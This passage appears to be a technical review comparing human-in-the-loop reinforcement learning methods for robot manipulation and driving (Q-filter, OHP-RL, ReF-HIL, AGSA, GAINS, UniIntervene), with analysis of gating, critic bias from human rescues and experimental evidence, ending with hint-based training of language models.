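The full method stacked three blocks in 99% of trials, compared with 1% for imitation alone and 0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Removing only the filter slowed learning on this task. On taller towers, where the robot also received a reward for each block it placed, the filter gave mixed results. Nair and colleagues suggest that more frequent reward makes the robot less dependent on demonstrations, and so less affected by flaws in them. They ran each method five times with three blocks, twice with four or five, and once with six, so chance could also explain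 some of the mixed results.

### A switch or a sliding weight

Suppose the critic's estimates in some state are 0.61 for the demonstrated action and 0.60 for the policy's, and the next update swaps them. The Q-filter then switches from full imitation to none, although each estimate changed by only 0.01. According to *SCAPE* (2021), a paper on teaching robots how stiffly to move, this switching tends to make the training updates oscillate and can stop the policy from settling.

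*Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (2021) replaced a smoothly decreasing imitation weight with a Q-filter in three simulated locomotion tasks, and total reward fell by 22%, 62% and 79%. The paper attributes the drops to the abrupt switching and to the critic, which is too unreliable early in training to judge the guide's actions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance* (2019) also reports a problem with the critic's comparison. A simple Q-filter performed much the same whether the controller it learned from was good or poor, and the paper attributes its own method's gains to a better comparison.

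In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) defend the hard switch. They argue that a sliding weight keeps pulling the policy towards human actions even after the policy has become better. Their robot compares its own action with a stored one and imitates only the one with the higher estimated value.

### Keeping the action the operator rejected

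OHP-RL, the method of Mo and colleagues, makes the same comparison as the Q-filter but uses a sliding weight. It also uses the movement the robot proposed just before the operator took over, which demonstrations don't include. OHP-RL stores the human action a_p as preferred and the robot's overridden proposal a_w as rejected.

These pairs go into a preference buffer, which starts with successful demonstrations. Steps that the robot takes by itself go into an online buffer, which starts with nearly random movements. Each update draws equally from both buffers, and the critic and policy learn from the actions that the robot or the operator actually carried out. The policy also receives a second loss, computed only on the preference buffer:

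$$L_{pref}=\beta(s)\big(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\big)$$

Here a is the current policy's action and β(s) is the gate. A constant sets the overall strength of this loss relative to the ordinary actor loss.

The bracketed expression treats corrections differently than an ordinary imitation loss does. Suppose the action is one-dimensional, the robot proposed 0, and the operator chose 0.4.

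| Policy's action now | Distance to the preferred action | Distance to the rejected action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The loss falls as the policy moves from the rejected action to the preferred one, then stays flat. A policy that goes past the preferred action therefore incurs no penalty, whereas SiLRI's squared imitation loss would pull it back. An operator who always stops a plug short of the best position would do less damage under this loss, because the policy can follow the critic the rest of the way. The loss is also flat on the far side of the rejected action, so a policy at −0.2 gets no push towards 0.4. The robot's real actions have six dimensions, and the pull towards the preferred action and the push away from the rejected one cancel completely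 only on the straight line through the two actions, beyond either end.

### What the gate measures

A neural network outputs β(s), a number between 0 and 1. In states from the preference buffer, training moves it towards

$$\beta_{target}(s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where ã is a new sample from the current policy. Mo and colleagues do not use the stored rejected action here because the robot may have improved since the takeover. In states from the online buffer, a penalty of β(s)² pushes the gate towards zero, to keep human guidance from spreading to situations in which nobody gave any.

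The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the entropy term, a bonus for varied actions, an accurate critic's Q values lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between any two lies between −1 and 1. This limits the target to between 0.27 and 0.73.

| Q of the human action | Q of the robot's action | OHP-RL's target | Q-filter's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 1 |
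| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0 |

The target alone therefore never closes the gate. A correction that is worse than the robot's own action by 0.3 still gets three quarters of the weight of one that is better by 0.3. This is the lingering pull that Wang and Wang warn about. However, a small error in the critic barely changes the target, while it can flip the Q-filter's decision. Dividing the difference by 0.1 before applying σ would move the targets for these two corrections to 0.05 and 0.95, but it would also make the gate more sensitive to the critic's errors.

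The penalty is what can bring the gate close to zero. Many states occur in both buffers, and there the two training terms compete. Let w be the share of a state's training samples that come from the preference buffer. The gate then minimises

$$(1-w)\,\beta^2+w\,(\beta-\beta_{target})^2$$

and the minimum is at β = w × β_target. If the state is equally common in both buffers, w is 0.5 and the gate settles at half the target, between 0.13 and 0.37.

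Since w can take any value from 0 to 1 while the target varies by a factor of less than three, w can easily outweigh the critic. Suppose a correction is worse than the robot's action by 0.3 in a state that occurs only in the preference buffer, and another correction is better by 0.3 in a state equally common in both buffers. The gate is 0.43 for the worse correction and only 0.29 for the better one, so the worse correction gets more weight.

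So the gate depends largely on where people have taken over, and less on whether their action was better. This is still a reasonable signal, since people tend to take over where the robot struggles, and w falls as the robot handles a state alone more often. But w can fall slowly. If the preference buffer holds 2,000 steps and the online buffer 20,000, a state with 10 human steps and 100 robot steps makes up the same share of each, so with equal sampling w is still 0.5.

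The preference loss uses only states where a person intervened, so the gate's value in other states does not affect the policy. The penalty still affects the policy because it also lowers the gate in intervention states that resemble those the robot handles alone.

Mo and colleagues report that the learned gate averages close to 0.5, but a perfectly fitted gate could average at most 0.37 over equal batches from both buffers. They probably averaged over intervention states alone, which would mean that those states overlapped little with the robot's own. Otherwise, the network fitted poorly or the critic's values fell outside the range 0 to 1.

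### Three tasks on a Franka arm

Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a Franka robot arm. In the easiest task, the robot had to press a bell from above, because a sideways approach would tip it over. Pushing a ball was harder because friction made its path difficult to predict. The hardest task was moving a sandbag, which changes shape when the robot grips it. The methods they compared with OHP-RL included HACO, which learns from interventions without using the task reward, and a modified version of PVP, which uses people's preference for their own action to train the critic rather than the policy.

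| Success without help (%) | OHP-RL | SiLRI | PVP (modified) | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the bell | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 64 | 0 |
| Push the ball | 70 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 26 | 6 |
| Move the sandbag | 68 | 66 | 34 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

The paper does not give the number of test trials or training runs. All its success rates are even percentages, which would fit 50 trials per rate. If so, OHP-RL beat SiLRI by a single trial on the sandbag, 34 successes to 33, and by 35 to 23 with the ball. Chance in the test trials would not usually produce a lead as large as the one with the ball. But a second training run could give a different policy, and the paper does not report how much policies vary between runs.

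Operators also intervened less as training with OHP-RL went on, which saved some human effort. The method's advantage is clearest on one of the three tasks.

### Which part of the gate helps

The bell task also served to test the gate itself.

| Version | Success (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss without the reward-based actor loss | 34 | 7.05 |
| Weight fixed at 0.5 | 76 | 2.40 |
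| Gate trained towards a constant target of 0.5 | 100 | 3.05 |
| Full OHP-RL | 100 | 2.44 |

The version with a constant target ignores the critic's comparison, but its gate still varies between states because the penalty lowers it where the robot often acts alone. An ideally fitted gate equals 0.5w. This gate was enough for a perfect success rate. Adding the critic's comparison cut the average time by 0.6 seconds, but the paper doesn't report the spread of the times.

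In a map of the learned gate, the critic-based target concentrated high values near the bell, where a sideways approach would tip it, while the constant target spread them widely. So the critic changed the gate in a sensible way. But this was the easiest task, which SiLRI and PVP also solved every time, so there was little room for the critic to improve the success rate. The same ablation with the ball would have been more informative.

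The comparison with a fixed weight of 0.5 is flawed for a different reason. The fixed weight is higher than 0.5w in every state where the robot ever acts alone, so this version followed people more strongly overall as well as more uniformly. A lower fixed weight might have closed some of the gap. Mo and colleagues conclude that the weight must vary between states, but to show this they would need to compare the gate with a fixed weight that has the same average effect.

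### Corrections that only lead to safety

A person can often see that a robot is in trouble without knowing the best way out. To simulate this, Mo and colleagues changed how operators intervened in the sandbag task. Operators normally moved the robot close to a good path. In the changed version, they only moved it to a safe region, which was not necessarily closer to the goal.

SiLRI's success fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. During training, SiLRI's success also stayed low for a long period, rose sharply and then declined again. Mo and colleagues attribute this to its imitation loss. OHP-RL's loss is flat beyond the correction, which probably helps because it does not penalise a robot that retreats and then keeps going for leaving the operator's position.

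This is close to the test that SiLRI lacks, one under a steady bias, but Mo and colleagues do not report how consistent the retreats were. They also did not test OHP-RL with a fixed weight in this experiment, so the result may come from the form of the loss and have little to do with the gate.

If each figure comes from 50 trials, OHP-RL's final lead of 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance in the test trials. The evidence that it declines less than SiLRI is weaker, because the two declines differ by 20 points with a standard error of about 13.

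### How a rescue misleads the critic

Any gate that compares Q values depends on a critic that learns while people intervene. Suppose a robot lets a plug slip off its socket, a mistake it cannot recover from alone. The operator takes over 10 steps later and has the plug in after another 20. With a discount factor of 0.98, the recorded return of the slip is 0.98³⁰, or 0.55. A clean insertion from the same state in 15 steps would earn 0.74. The slip's recorded return is therefore about three quarters that of a clean insertion, although without an operator it would be 0.

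The figure of 0.55 accurately describes training, where the operator does step in, but it is wrong for a robot that will later work alone. Learning from it can therefore lead to over-reliance.

Wang and Wang train their critic on recorded returns, so it learns a figure like this directly. HIL-SERL's critic instead updates each value from its estimate for the next state. A rescue raises the estimates around the takeover, and later updates can then raise the estimate for the mistake that came before it.

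In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five real tasks. They trained a model on demonstrations to estimate task progress, then used it to find stretches before a human takeover in which progress seemed to fall. HIL-SERL's critic assigned the actions in these stretches values 0.019 to 0.114 above the recorded return. Since that return includes the effect of the human's rescue, the overestimate is probably larger for a robot acting alone.

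Their method, PACT, lowers the critic's targets in these stretches whenever the critic rates the robot's action above the human's at takeover. It also trains the policy directly towards the human action. Average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On one insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the correction to the critic, so that correction seems to matter a good deal. However, PACT does not correct a critic that ranks the two takeover actions correctly but still overvalues a mistake.

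OHP-RL has no remedy of this kind. The robot's steps before a takeover go into its online buffer, where the preference loss does not apply. For those steps, the policy learns only from the critic, whose values the rescue has distorted. These errors can also lead to more rescues, and so to more errors. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that incorrect Q values in HIL-SERL can make the robot keep moving away from its target, which is one of the situations where people have to intervene. *Q-OIL* gives corrections an extra bonus and needed separate critics to keep that bonus from spreading back to the states before the takeover.

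### Why good corrections can look bad

The critic can also undervalue human actions. In OHP-RL, the value of a human action depends on what the policy would do next. If an operator lifts a plug to the right spot but the robot would then drop it, the critic gives the lift a low value. The gate then under-uses the correction by reducing its weight just when the robot most needs to learn from it. This is most likely early in training, before the value estimates for earlier steps reflect the reward for success. Zhao and colleagues make a related point about HIL-SERL and ConRFT, whose critics need the robot's own experience to become accurate and learn little from interventions that only stop it from straying.

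Mo and colleagues acknowledge that chance events in the real world can significantly distort value estimates when reward is rare, and that learning gets harder as tasks get longer. Their results fit this, since success was high on the short bell task and much lower on the other two.

### ReF-HIL: a second opinion on value

ReF-HIL, from Luo, Wang and colleagues, addresses both errors by training a separate pair of critics on human experience. These critics learn from demonstrations, takeovers that the operator continued to success, and attempts that ended in a state the operator marked as beyond recovery. They use implicit Q-learning, which learns values from recorded actions without estimating values for actions outside the data. ReF-HIL also uses the successful data to train a reference policy, whose action in state s is a_ref.

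Let I(s) be the separate critics' value for the reference action. Leaving out the averaging over two online critics and several time horizons, ReF-HIL adds two terms to the online critic's loss:

$$\big[I(s)-Q(s,a_{ref})\big]_+^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big[c+Q(s,a_{pre})-Q(s,a_{ref})\big]_+$$

The notation [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The squared term raises the online critic's estimate for the reference action if it is below I(s), but does not change higher estimates. The other term pushes the value of a_pre to at least c below the reference action's value, where a_pre is the robot's actions in up to ten steps before a takeover and c is the penalty for one step.

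For example, suppose c is 0.05 and I(s) is 0.7 in a state that both terms cover. The online critic estimates 0.4 for the reference action and 0.5 for the robot's mistake, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The floor raises the reference action's value to 0.7, which limits the mistake's value to 0.65. The order is now correct, but 0.65 may still be far too high for a mistake that the robot cannot undo. The critics therefore also learn from the states marked as beyond recovery, under the assumption that the robot never succeeds and receives a penalty for every further step.

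ReF-HIL also changes how the online critic values the next state. The critic uses the better of the policy's action and the reference action, so it can still assign a high value to an operator's good lift even if the policy would handle the next step badly.

ReF-HIL has no imitation loss inside its fence, a region around people's actions, so the policy there follows the critic alone. A network learns to score how close an action is to those people took in similar states, and an action is inside the fence if its score is at least 90% of the reference action's score. Like SiLRI's limit, the fence is wider where people's actions vary more. Outside the fence, ReF-HIL replaces the critic's estimate with a value that is lower than the reference action's value and falls further with distance. This prevents an overestimate for an untried action from attracting the policy.

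On the five tasks in which SiLRI and HIL-SERL did poorly, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training. Removing the changes to the critic lowered success on every task, most sharply in cable routing, from 95.0% to 46.7%. Removing the fence lowered success in cable routing by 18.3 percentage points, but on gear assembly it raised success from 95% to 100% and nearly halved the average episode length. The ReF-HIL team suggests that a fence helps little when a task needs only small adjustments, and can still rule out better actions, particularly if people's corrections are inconsistent.

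The team also followed the critic's estimates along one successful 57-step run of cable routing, which the robot completed alone. After about five minutes of training, the estimates were off by 0.136 on average with the full method and by 0.648 without the changes to the critic, mostly because the unchanged critic valued early steps far too low. This is good evidence that the unchanged critic undervalued useful actions, though it comes from a single run. The evidence on rescued mistakes is weaker. The ablation removed the floor and the correction of pre-takeover actions together, so it does not show how much the correction contributed.

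The team ran the 60 trials per task in three batches with the same final policy, so the reported spread measures variation between test batches, not between training runs. The comparison also leaves out OHP-RL, and no result shows whether OHP-RL's gate would improve with a better critic.

This correction to the critic depends on well-timed takeovers. ReF-HIL assumes that the robot's last ten steps before a takeover were worse than the reference action, so an overcautious operator who takes over from a robot that is doing well would make the critic lower its value estimates for ten good actions. *GAINS* (2026) instead treats inconsistent interventions as a source of uncertainty that the critic has to represent.

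## AGSA: a separate gate that calls for human takeovers

OHP-RL and ReF-HIL learn from the moments when an operator takes over, so their results depend on operators choosing those moments well. Other methods let a program decide when a person should take control. AGSA (agent-gated shared autonomy), from Xue and colleagues, trains such a program on people's opinions of its decisions.

### Who decides when to switch

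Much of this work builds on DAgger, an algorithm that lets a learner act, records what an expert would do in the states the learner reaches, and trains the learner to copy the expert. At each step, DAgger makes a weighted random choice between carrying out the learner's action and the expert's. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this works badly with human experts, because a driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time perceives a lag and may overcorrect, which makes the recorded actions worse.

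HG-DAgger lets the person control the action gate. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then has sole control until handing it back, and the learner trains only on the person's actions during these takeovers and on the initial demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger on a simulated two-lane road with stationary cars. Both methods started from the same policy and added about 2,000 human actions in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more often. HG-DAgger's drawback is that someone has to watch the whole time. Kelly and colleagues also warn that it does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

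EnsembleDAgger, from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, gives the gate to the system. It trains several copies of the policy and lets the learner act only if

$$\lVert \bar a(s)-a_{expert}\rVert^2\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}(s)\le\chi$$

where ā(s) is the copies' average action and Var(s) measures how much they disagree. The limit on disagreement rests on an assumption that experts stay away from dangerous states, so states unlike those in the training data are more likely to be near danger.

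This gate decides when the person should take over, but the person still has to steer. The rule compares the learner's action with the expert's, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert as supplying an action at every step. Someone also has to set the two thresholds. Kelly and colleagues suggest learning a threshold for disagreement by recording the disagreement each time a person takes over and averaging the last quarter of the records. They used this threshold to assess the finished policy and proposed using it as a gate in later work.

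*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) measures risk by using reward to learn how likely the robot is to reach its goal, and calls for help when the estimate is too low. This requires a reward for reaching the goal, which AGSA is designed to work without.

### Two operators and 100 failures

If people control the gate, the learner can use their takeovers as a training signal. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover, so the learner can improve without near-optimal corrections to copy. However, if the operator reacts late, the penalty falls on a later action than the one that caused the trouble.

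*GAINS* measured how consistent this timing is. Two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would intervene. Over half of their interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, a third of a second at 30 frames a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100, or over 3.3 seconds. The sample was only two people, and after the first viewing they knew what was coming, which could have made their timing more or less consistent than in live training.

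With such timing, the same action in the same state may lead to a takeover once and to success another time. An ordinary critic reduces these outcomes to one average. GAINS instead trains two critics that each estimate 25 quantiles of the return, which together describe its spread. During training, the robot samples several actions from its policy, averages only the quantiles below a threshold for each, and carries out the action with the highest average.

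Suppose one action always returns 6.5, and another returns 10 three times out of four and −1 the rest of the time, when the operator steps in. The risky action has the higher overall average, 7.25. But the worst half of its outcomes average 4.5 and the worst 70% average 6.07, so a robot using either of these averages chooses the steady action. At 90%, the risky action's average is 6.94, so the robot chooses it instead. GAINS used 50% for two of its simulated tasks and 70% for the other two.

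In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene and trained policies supplied the corrective movements. GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes, which the paper reports as 44% above RLIF. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, its success rate passed 90% within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, probably because the operator's view was partly blocked and interventions came late.

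These results support GAINS as a learning method more than they support the explanation based on inconsistent timing. Removing the cautious choice of actions reduced success at arranging boxes by 13.4% and increased safety violations. Removing a change to the critic's loss caused a larger drop, 30.7%, but that change helps the critic learn from rare, large rewards and has little to do with inconsistent timing. The team never varied how consistent the operators were. It also used GAINS to train the policies that supplied corrections on the two hardest simulated tasks, which may have favoured GAINS in the comparison.

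### How AGSA's gate learns

Xue and colleagues illustrate the problem with four moments from one drive in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The car is safe at times t₁ and t₄ but points in the wrong direction at t₂ and t₃. A gate based on uncertainty is unlikely to call for help at t₂, because uncertainty reflects how complex the surroundings are and matches the real danger poorly. A gate trained to copy people's takeovers is likely to call needlessly at t₄, as described earlier. AGSA's gate is likely to call at t₂ and t₃, and only slightly more likely to call at t₄ than at t₁. This single drive was chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how often each error occurs.

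AGSA trains two programs, a learner that acts and a gate that decides who acts. The gate has its own critic, which estimates the long-term value of calling a person, Q_g(s,1), and of leaving the learner in control, Q_g(s,0). It calls when the first value is higher. The person then controls the machine for a fixed number of steps, four in the main experiments, and answers two questions:

- Was the call warranted? A yes gives the gate a reward of 1 and a no gives 0.
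- Was this takeover better than the previous one, worse, or about the same? These answers train a reward model r̂(s,a), which scores individual steps.

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers takeover A to takeover B depends on their total scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

If the scores for A's steps add up to 2 and those for B's add up to 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer A 73% of the time. The gate's reward is the answer to the first question plus 0.03 times the reward model's score, so there is no direct penalty for a call that the person considers needless.

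The learner receives −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for its other steps. As with RLIF, it must learn which earlier actions led to the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 10 steps away still counts as −0.90. The learner never imitates the person or trains on the person's steps, and its run ends at the takeover. A successful rescue therefore cannot raise the value of the mistake before it, which can happen in HIL-SERL.

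But this reward contains nothing about the task. A learner that stands still in a safe place would earn a perfect score if nobody took over. *GAINS* reports a failure of this kind when RLIF had no success reward. On a cabinet-opening task, RLIF kept pace for about 3,000 steps and then deteriorated, because it learned mainly to avoid interventions. AGSA relies on its gate to call for help when the learner is stuck as well as when it is in danger.

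### What the performance bound guarantees

Let η(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy earns. Xue and colleagues prove that the learner and the person together, under AGSA's gate, earn at least

$$\eta(\pi_b)\ge\max\{\eta(\pi_{guide}),\,\eta(\pi_{agent})\}-\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest error of the reward model in any state and for any action. With a perfect reward model, the combination is at least as good as the better of the two alone.

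The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound very sensitive to errors. An error of ε at every step can add up to ε/(1 − γ) in each of the two values that the gate compares, and the gate can then choose wrongly at every step. With γ = 0.99, the bound subtracts 20,000ε, while no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Largest reward error ε | Amount subtracted | Guarantee if the better of the two earns 80 |
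|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 78 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.005 | 100 | −20 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | −920 |

A policy cannot earn less than 0, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. This requires the reward model to be accurate to within half a percent of the reward range everywhere, including in states absent from its training data. A reward model trained on comparisons of a few steps is unlikely to achieve this. The bound in a second theorem, about the learner acting alone, subtracts twice as much, so it is informative only if ε is below 0.0025.

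A gate can be good even when its bound is uninformative. For example, adding 0.2 to every step's score can make ε 0.2, in which case the bound subtracts 4,000. But the addition doesn't change any comparison between takeovers of equal length. It also raises both of the gate's values equally, so the gate makes the same decisions in the theorem's setting.

The theorem also assumes a gate trained only on the reward model, whereas the gate in the experiments learns mostly from whether people considered its calls for a takeover warranted. The case for AGSA therefore rests on the experiments.

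### Tests with simulated people

The first experiments used three simulated bodies that learn to move forward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Trained policies at three skill levels took the place of people. The scores below are averages over the skill levels, where 100 is roughly a reference expert's score.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 21 | 22 | 22 |
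| Imitation with a gate that copies takeovers | 50 | 35 | 18 |
| RLIF | 92 | 83 | 16 |
| AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| AGSA with an uncertainty gate | 81 | 18 | 22 |
| AGSA with a gate that copies takeovers | 90 | 6 | 77 |
| AGSA without comparisons of takeovers | 72 | 36 | 83 |
| AGSA without judgements of calls | 82 | 100 | 85 |

The fifth and sixth rows are the most informative about the gate, because they replace the gate but keep the learner's −1 signal. On Walker2d, both replacement gates did far worse than AGSA's own. On Hopper, the gate that copies takeovers did almost as well as AGSA's. Comparisons of takeovers mattered more than judgements of individual calls, even though the comparisons have less weight in the gate's reward.

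Xue and colleagues say that AGSA scored highest in every setting, but RLIF beat it 115 to 114 with the weakest guide on Walker2d. That guide performed at about 15% of the expert level, so both learners far surpassed it. AGSA's Hopper score fell from 94 to 31 when takeovers lasted 10 steps instead of 4.

The simulated people gave poor demonstrations but made excellent judgements. The researchers computed the comparisons from the simulator's true reward, and judged each call for a takeover by checking whether a value function rated the guide's action above the learner's. AGSA is meant for tasks without a reward, but in these experiments the feedback gave it information about the reward. The results show that AGSA can cope with bad demonstrations, but they do not show whether it can cope with bad judgements.

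### Tests with students at the keyboard

In MetaDrive, the participants were college students with little or no experience of the simulator. The researchers added random delays and speed changes to imitate remote driving. Each interactive method trained for 20,000 steps, and then the learner drove alone on new maps. PVP, like RLIF, relies on a person to watch and take over. BCVA calls for help when its learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal is low, much as ThriftyDAgger does. Safety cost counts events such as collisions and leaving the road.

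| Method | Steps involving a person (%) | Safety cost in training | Test success (%) | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 100 | 64 | 17 | 6.1 |
| RLIF | 100 | 63 | 19 | 3.9 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 87 | 55 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Gate that copies takeovers | 47 | 66 | 0 | 1.9 |
| BCVA | 65 | 74 | 6 | 5.0 |
| AGSA | 40 | 51 | 40 | 5.8 |

AGSA needed the least human involvement and had the lowest safety cost in training. Its success rate was twice RLIF's, though it still failed on six drives out of ten. Its safety cost per test drive was also higher than RLIF's, perhaps only because it drove farther. It earned an average reward of 264 per drive, compared with RLIF's 170, so the safety cost per unit of reward was about the same.

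In a survey with a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 for AGSA and 4.7 for RLIF, and their anxiety at 2.0 for AGSA and 4.3 for RLIF. The gate that copies takeovers scored close to AGSA, with 2.0 for concentration and 2.2 for anxiety. Most of the relief therefore seems to come from no longer having to watch the agent, whichever gate calls for the takeovers.

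### Are people better judges afterwards?

AGSA assumes that people's judgements are accurate, even if their driving is not. People have more time to think when judging than when driving, and Xue and colleagues argue that comparing two attempts is also easier than choosing the best action. Their argument is plausible, but the psychology studies they cite, on adaptation and on decisions under risk, did not test people on judgements like these.

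The timing study in *GAINS* gives some reason for doubt, because its operators disagreed with themselves even though they were watching videos and did not have to steer. An operator who marks frame 100 on one viewing and frame 130 on another would probably also give different answers about whether a call at frame 115 was warranted. AGSA's question is easier in clear cases, since the person judges a given moment and doesn't have to find it.

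Extra time also doesn't let anyone see what the learner would have done if the person had not taken over. A driver who is overcautious near a hazard may consider a needless call there justified, and the gate will learn the same caution, which is a form of over-reliance that the feedback cannot correct.

Two successive takeovers can be hard to compare because they may start in different situations. A skilled recovery from a skid could end in a worse position than careless driving on an empty road. The reward model requires comparisons of outcomes, but people may judge skill instead.

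Random ranking errors do limited damage. If people rank two takeovers correctly 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the gap between the takeovers' scores at log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. At 70% the gap shrinks to 0.85, but the better takeover still scores higher. If a shared bias made people choose the worse takeover 70% of the time, the gap would become −0.85, and more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

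The gate can also fail to call for a takeover when one is needed. People judge only the calls it makes, so they give no feedback on a missed call, and they may not have been watching when it happened. Under-use is therefore harder to notice than in HG-DAgger, where the person sees everything. AGSA's low safety cost in training suggests that missed calls were not a serious problem in MetaDrive. However, crashes in a simulator are harmless, and a real car would probably still need a supervisor.

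AGSA did well with real judgements in the driving experiment, but the experiment does not show how accurate those judgements were or how much accuracy the method needs. Reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of the simulated answers in MuJoCo would be a simple test of how much accuracy it needs, and reversing answers only near hazards would test the effect of a shared bias.

### When a program also does the rescuing

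AGSA still needs a person for every takeover. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) automate most takeovers as well. They argue that people intervene mostly because a robot has stopped making progress, and less often because it is in danger.

Their system trains a value model on recorded successes and failures, then freezes it. The model estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. If V_t is this value at step t and ΔV_t its latest change, the risk of being stuck is

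$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^i\,(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i})$$

A robot stuck at V = 0.4 for eight steps has a risk of 0.017, and one whose V rises by 0.01 per step has a risk of −0.017. A network learns to predict this risk, and under the stated rule the gate calls for a human takeover when the prediction is at least 0. The factor 1 − V_t is meant to reduce the risk near the end of a task, but it cannot change the sign of R_t, so under this rule it doesn't affect when an accurate prediction triggers a takeover.

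When the gate opens, the system searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation that later improved. A separate policy then moves the robot towards that improved state. An operator takes over only if the situation is unsafe or unfamiliar.

AGSA averaged 88% success on five real tasks, including inserting a RAM card and folding a towel, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL. People controlled 14.6% of training steps with AGSA and 34.3% with HIL-SERL. Each success rate comes from 20 trials per task. The gate depends entirely on the value model, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated model would trigger recovery too early or too late.

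The follow-up, *UniIntervene++*, tested UniIntervene and HIL-SERL again on a partly different set of tasks. Both averaged 83.7% success, so the earlier advantage in success may not be reliable. UniIntervene still required less human effort, with people controlling 18.8% of steps, compared with 54.0% under HIL-SERL.

UniIntervene++ replaces the frozen gate with one that keeps learning as the robot improves. The gate chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and CodePolicy, a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The gate loses some reward each time it uses the controller or CodePolicy.

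If a gate always chose a reliable helper, it would never detect that the robot had improved. UniIntervene++ therefore reserves stretches of training in which the robot must act alone, and lengthens them after repeated passes. These stretches check for over-reliance during training, although the team did not test how much they contribute. In a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

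Average success was 89.7%, and people controlled only 0.77% of training steps. But people and software helpers together controlled 56% of the steps, slightly more than people alone did under HIL-SERL, so the robot received about as much guidance, nearly all of it from software. Without CodePolicy, success fell to 0% on both tasks tested. Replacing the learned gate with fixed probabilities of choosing each controller lowered success much less, from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on the towel task. So the gate helped, but most of the time saved for operators depended on having a program that could already do much of the task.

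## Hints and teacher signals in training language models

Training methods for language models often replace the live person, as UniIntervene++ does. In these methods, the replacement is a written hint or a teacher model. The training program controls when the model gets help, whereas some coding agents can choose to ask a person a question mid-task.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, developers have it write several attempts at each problem and give each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The state can be the whole problem, in which case a gate sets how much help that problem gets, or a single step within an attempt.

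A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has no critic. It compares each attempt's reward r_i with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, but then the model has little left to learn.

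Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that a group of G attempts at a problem contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. With eight attempts, that probability is 57% for a problem the model solves one time in ten, but only 8% for one it solves one time in a hundred.

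### Guide: a hint after total failure

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, introduced Guide, a training method in which the model first makes k attempts at a problem without help. The program adds a hint to the prompt only if all of them fail, and the model then makes k more. GPT-4o wrote the hints from reference solutions, with instructions to point to useful concepts and strategies without giving away key steps. For one algebra problem, the hint suggests substituting x for a²/4.

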